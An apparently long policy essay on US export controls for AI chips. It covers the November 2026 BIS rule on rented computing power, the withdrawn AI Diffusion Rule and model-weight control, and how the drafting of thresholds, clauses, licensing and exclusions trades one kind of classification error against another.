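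A partial purchase is harder to classify. If two unrelated Chinese investors each buy 30 percent of a company, Chinese owners hold 60 percent of it, but neither investor is obviously its parent. BIS uses a percentage for another purpose in its Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least 50 percent owned, individually or in aggregate, by businesses on certain restricted lists (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until January 10, 2027.

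An ownership percentage would give the data centre operator a number to check, but buyers could keep their stake at 49 percent. A test based on the parent company can cover a buyer who controls a company with a smaller stake, but the operator would have to judge who is in control. Either test would miss a company whose Chinese founder had moved its headquarters to Singapore, if it had no Chinese parent.

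### What the rule withdrew

The November rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had also tried to control total computing power. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, though close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries could each import chips totalling at most 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data centre companies could get separate allowances, which Faegre Drinker (2025) describes as cumulative TPP allocations.

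These limits applied to whole countries, so they would have restricted Polish universities and Indian hospitals along with Chinese customers renting computing power in Malaysia. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the European Commission objected that it gave some EU members less access than others. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The new rule focuses on the customer, which fits the purpose better, except in the five countries where it again requires licences for almost everyone.

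BIS kept two parts of the old rule: an exception for approved chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

### A control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule had also created ECCN 4E091, which covered a model's weights instead of the chips that trained it. It applied to unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It exempted those less powerful than the best published model, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

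The threshold was easy to state, but critics doubted that it identified dangerous models. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, had argued in 2024 that training compute is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities, because better data and methods can get more out of the same calculations. DeepSeek's V3, for example, came close to the best American models, though outside estimates put its training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A threshold based on tests of a model's abilities would avoid this problem, but officials would have to agree on the tests, and developers could train models to do badly on them.

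The exemption for published weights was a more basic weakness, because it let developers avoid the control by spreading their weights as widely as possible. A company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for everyone. BIS had reasons for the exemption, since export rules generally don't cover published information and nobody can retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

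Like the chip rules, the control failed to cover remote use. It applied only to the file of weights, so a foreign customer could query a controlled model over the internet without receiving the weights. By withdrawing 4E091, BIS left unpublished weights without a control of their own, just as it began to restrict remote use of the chips that produce them.

### Early reactions

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule and said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That overstates the policy, because BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider licences for H200 sales to China, and it will consider them for rentals too.

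Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government also put the rule into effect before taking comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Supporters could answer that advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign long rental contracts. But BIS will hear about problems with "linked data centers" only once companies are already trying to comply. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

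The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could reasonably complain if BIS now treated its past rentals as violations.

The five-country requirement seems to have had the fastest effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have put loans for some projects on hold. A summary of the same article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Some of that business was presumably the Chinese rentals that BIS wanted to stop. A halt to all shipments also affects the Malaysian bank, though licences could restore its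 supply if BIS grants them quickly.

The same summary reports that Chinese developers are expected to train models at home and run them overseas. The limit would still let them serve many users. By the theoretical-maximum calculation used earlier for the H20, 757 H200s could serve a 70-billion-parameter model to about 75,000 people at once, and a company could rent a similar number of chips at each of several unlinked sites.

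Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule doesn't apply, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported. American officials can inspect a site in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia, and can order it to cut off a customer. But a Chinese company can train the same model there and download the same weights. The House has passed a remote-access bill that could give BIS firmer authority over renting computing power. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expect that bill or something similar to advance, but warn that badly designed restrictions would harm American interests.

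## Which drafting choices would reduce these errors?

A company that wants more rented chips than the November 2026 rule allows can split them between unconnected data centres. Drafters could close that gap by counting all the chips a customer rents anywhere, but then every cloud company would need to know what its rivals rent to the same customer. Most drafting choices similarly reduce one kind of error but increase another, or leave the checking to somebody else. Which kind of error is preferable depends partly on how quickly officials can correct it, and American export licensing has slowed since 2023.

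### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, and a court decides afterwards what a standard required. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to follow and enforce.

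A rule is therefore worth its extra cost when many people have to apply it. If officials spend $5 million working out a precise chip limit that saves exporters $1,000 of legal advice on each shipment, the limit recovers its cost after 5,000 shipments.

Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires. Clear chip limits help designers as much as officials. Nvidia could read the 2,400 threshold for total processing performance (TPP) in the regulations and build the H20 with a TPP of 2,368. A standard such as "chips useful for training large AI models" would have given Nvidia no number to design around, but every exporter would have had to guess how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would interpret it.

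Vague standards cause fewer problems for AI chips than for most goods, because there are few designs and many shipments. If BIS decided how a standard applied to a new accelerator and published the decision, everyone shipping that accelerator could treat it as a rule.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why even a careful rule misfires. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. If officials judged each driver individually, the age would be only a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only where officials follow it even when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose. DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's book that he doesn't think this makes such rules defective. When a bad case turns up, lawmakers have to decide whether to keep the rule or revise it.

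Officials can more easily correct a rule that covers too much than one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Turning away a bear seems to need more authority than admitting a well-behaved guide dog, because it widens the rule instead of narrowing it. Similarly, BIS can license a harmless chip above its limit, but it can't simply stop a worrying chip below it. It had to send Nvidia a special letter to stop the H20. Drafters therefore have a reason to write export controls slightly too broadly and license the exceptions, provided the licences arrive in time.

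### What the rule counts

An export rule can set limits on chips, boards, whole systems or a buyer's total computing power. Chips are the easiest to measure because their speeds are on the data sheet, but a buyer can collect many that each fall just below the limit. A limit on systems misses machines that the buyer connects after delivery, as the computer limits of the 1990s did.

A limit on total capacity closes both gaps, but officials then have to know who owns what. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule also let a single buyer in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, so anyone who set up ten companies could have received about 17,000.

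The total also leaves out any chip that the definition of a controlled chip misses, such as the H20 under the November 2026 rule.

### Several measures, floors and bands

If a rule joins its limits with "and", a designer can avoid it by keeping a chip below any one of them. Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule by slowing the connections on chips that were otherwise over the limit. A rule that uses "or" is much harder to design around, because a chip has to stay below every limit, but it will usually also catch some ordinary product that exceeds only one. A limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second on memory speed alone would catch the H20, but also the RTX 5090, a gaming card whose memory runs at about 1,800.

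The drafter also has to choose between an open-ended floor and a closed band. A floor covers every faster chip made later, including gaming cards once they are fast enough. A band, like those in the January 2026 chip tariff, covers only the products the drafter had in mind. Within a few years it will probably cover nothing on sale, because manufacturers will have replaced those chips.

A band works well for a charge on a known product but poorly for a security control, because each new chip is usually a greater concern than the last and may exceed the band's upper limit.

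Whichever form drafters choose, they can name the product they are targeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 in its summary, although it defines its limits only by numbers. Naming the product takes little effort and lets any reader check whether the numbers fit it.

### Products inside other products

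A rule that covers chips but not the products containing them misses most accelerators, as the April 2025 tariff exemption did. Extending it to every product containing a chip can bring in robots and medical scanners.

One compromise is to cover a product only if controlled chips make up at least half of its value. A $300,000 server with $240,000 of accelerators would be covered, and a $30,000 humanoid with a $3,000 chip would not. This test would also make it harder to evade controls by hiding a chip inside a civilian computer, which worried BIS. A smuggler who hid a $25,000 chip this way would need a computer with more than $25,000 of other parts to avoid the controls. But exporters can misstate values, as importers often do.

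### Design, marketing and use

A rule can depend on what a product is designed for. BIS took this approach with its control on machines for making fibre composites, which are used in aircraft and missiles. The old text covered machines "to manufacture" certain materials. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2011) changed the wording to "specially designed or modified" so that the control would not cover common textile looms.

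Product classification works for looms because a cloth mill and a missile factory buy different machines, but it works badly for AI accelerators because Nvidia designs the same chip for hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories.

Marketing is easy to check, but the manufacturer decides how to market its product. Actual use is closest to what officials care about, but it hasn't happened yet when the goods ship, and often only the buyer knows what it will be. A sensible approach would test physical features at the border and handle changes of use through a separate duty on the buyer, as the November 2026 rule partly does.

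### Borrowed lists

Drafters borrow customs codes because traders already have them and customs computers can apply them automatically. But other people change those codes for their own reasons. In 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative had to rewrite four exclusions from the duties on Chinese goods because statistical codes were changing on July 1. The exclusion for certain pump parts had to list four codes for goods arriving after that date, according to the Federal Register notice.

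A drafter can avoid this by citing the list as it stood on a fixed date, but importers then have to keep an out-of-date list. It is better to use the code only as a first filter and add a limit in words, as the 2026 drone tariff did with "for use in UAS".

### Presumptions and catch-alls

A presumption, like the one in the foundry rule, determines who has to prove what. It saves officials from finding out what each chip does, but it burdens honest companies that lack the accepted kind of proof. A presumption does the least harm when companies can rebut it with facts about the product, although front companies can exploit that, as BIS feared when it narrowed the foundry rule.

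A catch-all phrase covers products the drafter did not foresee, but exporters of unrelated goods have to check whether it applies to them. BIS replaced one such phrase with named entries in 2023.

### Limits that age

A fixed limit on computing power catches more ordinary products as they get faster. Hardware below the limit also becomes more useful, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

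Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued for two years, the 757 H200s that a data centre may rent out without a licence could train a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 in about 19 days instead of 154.

Published work on compute thresholds, most of it about models rather than chips, supports using them only as a first filter. Sara Hooker pointed out that a count of training operations leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, and she favoured limits that adjust as the field changes over fixed numbers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training thresholds in 2024 because officials can measure computing power early and it roughly tracks a model's ability. But they argued that crossing a threshold should prompt a closer look and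 not by itself decide what a developer must do.

For chips, this suggests scheduled revisions. The Harmonized System is revised every five years, which is too slow for accelerators, and the chip entries in the export list have no revision schedule. A duty to review the rule is weak because nothing happens if officials do it late or keep the result private. An expiry date would force a decision, but buyers would wait for it, and a lapse would end the controls on every chip at once. It would be safer to let only the exemptions expire. If officials did nothing, the limit for gaming cards would rise to match the fastest card on general sale, and the main control would stay in place.

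### One clause, written three ways

Suppose a drafter wants to stop buyers in arms-embargoed countries from getting hardware that can train or run large AI models, and to leave other trade alone. Here are three versions of a clause for such exports:

- **Clause A, by tariff code:** An exporter needs a licence for any product of subheading 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30.
- **Clause B, by performance:** An exporter needs a licence for any chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and for any product containing one.
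- **Clause C, by performance and use:** An exporter needs a licence for a product covered by clause B if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in a data centre.

The humanoid's chip below is illustrative. The miner is the Pandaminer, whose gaming GPUs each have a TPP of roughly 140.

| Product | Likely code | TPP per chip | Should a licence apply? | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
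| Nvidia H200 module | 8473.30 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D gaming card | 8473.30 | 4,707 | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 8471.50 | Far above 2,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid robot | 8479.89 | 3,000 | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Cryptocurrency miner | 8543.70 | 140 | No | No | No | No |
| Nvidia H20 module | 8473.30 | 2,368 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |

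Clause A gets five of the six right, but that score overstates how well it works. The test leaves out the ordinary office servers, motherboards and empty chassis that share its codes, and Clause A would require licences for all of them. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, and requiring a licence for every server shipment could greatly increase that number. Clause A also misses a loose H200 chip, which belongs in heading 8542.

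Clause B misclassifies three products, and a drafter can fix each error. Adding a second test, for memory speeds of 2,000 gigabytes per second or more, would cover the H20, which reaches 4,000. The half-of-value test would exclude the humanoid. An exemption for cards with less than 32 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards would exempt the RTX 4090 D, which has 24 gigabytes.

The repaired clause classifies all six products correctly, but only because each repair was fitted to one of them. It would also catch the RTX 5090, which has exactly 32 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 6,700, although that is just as much a gaming card. Drafters should test a clause on products they did not use to write it, including ones announced but not yet sold.

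Clause C also gets five right, but it depends on what the exporter knows. A buyer who claims to run a gaming café can put the cards in servers. An H200 sold to a distributor might need no licence if the exporter has no reason to suspect where it will end up. It would help to require a licence for anything above the limit unless the exporter can show that it is going somewhere other than a data centre. But addressing the Pentagon's concern would then depend on the paperwork of honest sellers, who would have to collect evidence about every buyer of a gaming card.

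### Asking first

Exporters can ask BIS how it classifies a product, much as importers can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for a ruling. The Export Administration Regulations' *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives BIS 14 calendar days to classify a product, about half the usual wait for a customs ruling, and 30 to give an advisory opinion.

CBP publishes its rulings, so anyone can notice that it treated two similar robots differently. BIS keeps its classification answers confidential, so two companies with similar chips could get different answers and never know. Publishing the answers with trade secrets removed would give exporters precedents at little expense.

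A broad control also relies on licences to let harmless goods through, and licensing has become slower. The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20 percent, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Some applications in its survey had been pending for one to two years, and 56 percent of companies said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. The averages are official figures, but the council's members want to sell to China and so have an interest in complaining.

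Even for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters, found average waits much longer than the official 38 days, but it over-represented semiconductor companies.

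By law, BIS must settle an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. A July 2026 letter to the agency, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and says the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff.

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes using language models to classify goods so that officers can review licences faster. That should work best for numerical limits, which a program can check against a data sheet. It would help less in determining who controls a buyer. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that the agency was examining applications more closely, so some of the delay is also deliberate.

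### Exclusions

Drafters can also let companies request relief when a rule catches their product by mistake. When the United States imposed Section 301 duties on Chinese goods, importers could request exclusions. They had to describe the product by its physical features, and an exclusion covered identical goods no matter who imported them. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2021 that the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative had denied about 87 percent of some 53,000 requests.

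An exclusion can misfire in the same way as the rule it corrects. In 2021 a cryptocurrency company, Atlas Power, imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards, which contain a data-centre GPU whose graphics features Nvidia had disabled. One exclusion covered circuit boards "for rendering images onto computer screens ('graphics processing modules')", and another covered boards that enhance a computer's graphics ("accelerator modules"). Atlas argued that these names covered all GPUs and all accelerators.

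The U.S. Court of International Trade rejected this argument on January 27, 2026, in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*. It held that the words in brackets were only examples, so a board that could not draw pictures did not qualify, and Atlas still owed the 25 percent duty. On that reasoning, an AI accelerator with no graphics function would not qualify either, although most people would now call it an "accelerator module".

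The court also rejected Atlas's argument that its boards were "unfinished" because they ran too slowly until Nvidia sent new firmware after import. The decision came more than four years after the first shipment. Even a successful claim would have needed a formal protest, because refunds were not automatic.

### Comment before effect

The best evidence for early comment comes from the connected vehicles rule, which BIS narrowed in response to comments before it applied to anyone.

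BIS has often done the reverse with chips. The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and both the comment period and the grace period for most companies ended on May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Comments filed near the deadline could not have changed what companies had to do that day. The November 2026 rule also came before its comment period, and it gave exporters little relief beyond a conditional 30 days for goods already in transit, according to Morrison Foerster.

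Advance notice lets Chinese buyers stockpile, so a compromise would be to put an urgent rule into force at once but have it expire after about nine months. To keep the rule, BIS would have to answer the comments and reissue it before then. A slow agency could miss the deadline, so the expiry would work best if it restored the previous rule instead of leaving exporters with no rule.

### A separate code for AI chips

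Some analysts want accelerators to have their own customs code. The United States can create a ten-digit statistical code without waiting for the next edition of the international code system. A committee of three agencies decides on these codes, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee*. A new code must normally cover at least $1 million of trade a year, have at least three importers or exporters reporting shipments in an average month, and have a clear description that customs can apply. A code requested by March 15 can take effect on July 1. The committee can't change a duty, so the new code would only produce trade data.

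AI chips would easily meet the trade volume tests, but neither USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) nor its *Spring 2026 Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) lists a request for AI chips, GPUs or servers. The spring list includes a request for automated laboratory machines, whose new number would take them out of the catch-all line they share with humanoids.

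Writing the description would be the hard part. In the autumn round the committee denied a code for battery cells containing silicon anode material as "Not Administrable". It gave no further reason on the list, but an officer can't see the anode in a sealed cell or a chip's TPP. The committee prefers physical descriptions, so "processor modules with high-bandwidth memory" would have a better chance. That would cover the A100, H100, H200, H20 and MI325X and leave out current gaming cards. It would miss the RTX 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory, and servers would need a second code.

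Export records already contain something similar. In 2024 the Census Bureau created two filing codes for chips shipped under the exception for hardware just below the main limits, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Exporters using the exception must also tell BIS the chip's TPP, the parties, the quantity and the value. The codes cover only that exception, and foreign customs offices don't use them, so nobody can use them to compare US export records with the importing country's records.

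The codes that importers declare under the January 2026 chip tariff also separate some AI hardware from other goods, but unlike a statistical code, they would disappear if the tariff ended.

### Where the comparison with tariffs fails

Customs can correct a wrong duty by refunding the money or sending a bill. If BIS wrongly allows a chip to be exported, it can fine the exporter, but the chip stays abroad. Tariff rules and export controls should therefore tolerate different errors.

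Let p be the chance that a product is one the rule is meant to catch, H the harm of letting such a product through, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the product is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

For a duty, either mistake might cost about $500 in paperwork and interest, so the rule should cover the product if p is above 50 percent. For a chip, suppose a needless licence costs $5,000 in delay and a wrongly released chip does $95,000 of harm. The rule should then cover the chip if p is above 5 percent, which means a drafter should accept up to 19 needless licences to stop one bad sale. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a clause that would be clumsy as a tariff can be reasonable as an export control.

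Critics of the controls can answer that exporters don't recover lost sales either. Nvidia did not recover the $4.5 billion it wrote off on the H20, and a customer who waits a year for a licence may switch permanently to a Chinese supplier. If C were also $95,000, the limit for p would return to 50 percent. Much of the argument over how strict chip controls should be is about the sizes of C and H, which nobody has measured well.

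The harm from an export error also depends on quantity. Ten misclassified H200s would make little difference to a Chinese AI company, but 10,000 would make a great deal, so drafters can use a much looser test for small shipments, as long as one buyer can't place many small orders. The harm also fades over time, because a chip that is valuable today will be slow in five years, although any model trained on it will remain.

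Rented computing power falls between the two cases. A cloud company can cut off a customer the day it discovers a mistake, but an exporter cannot cut off access to a chip already in Shenzhen. However, a customer who has finished training may have downloaded the model before being cut off, so this advantage does not justify a looser limit for rentals than for shipments.
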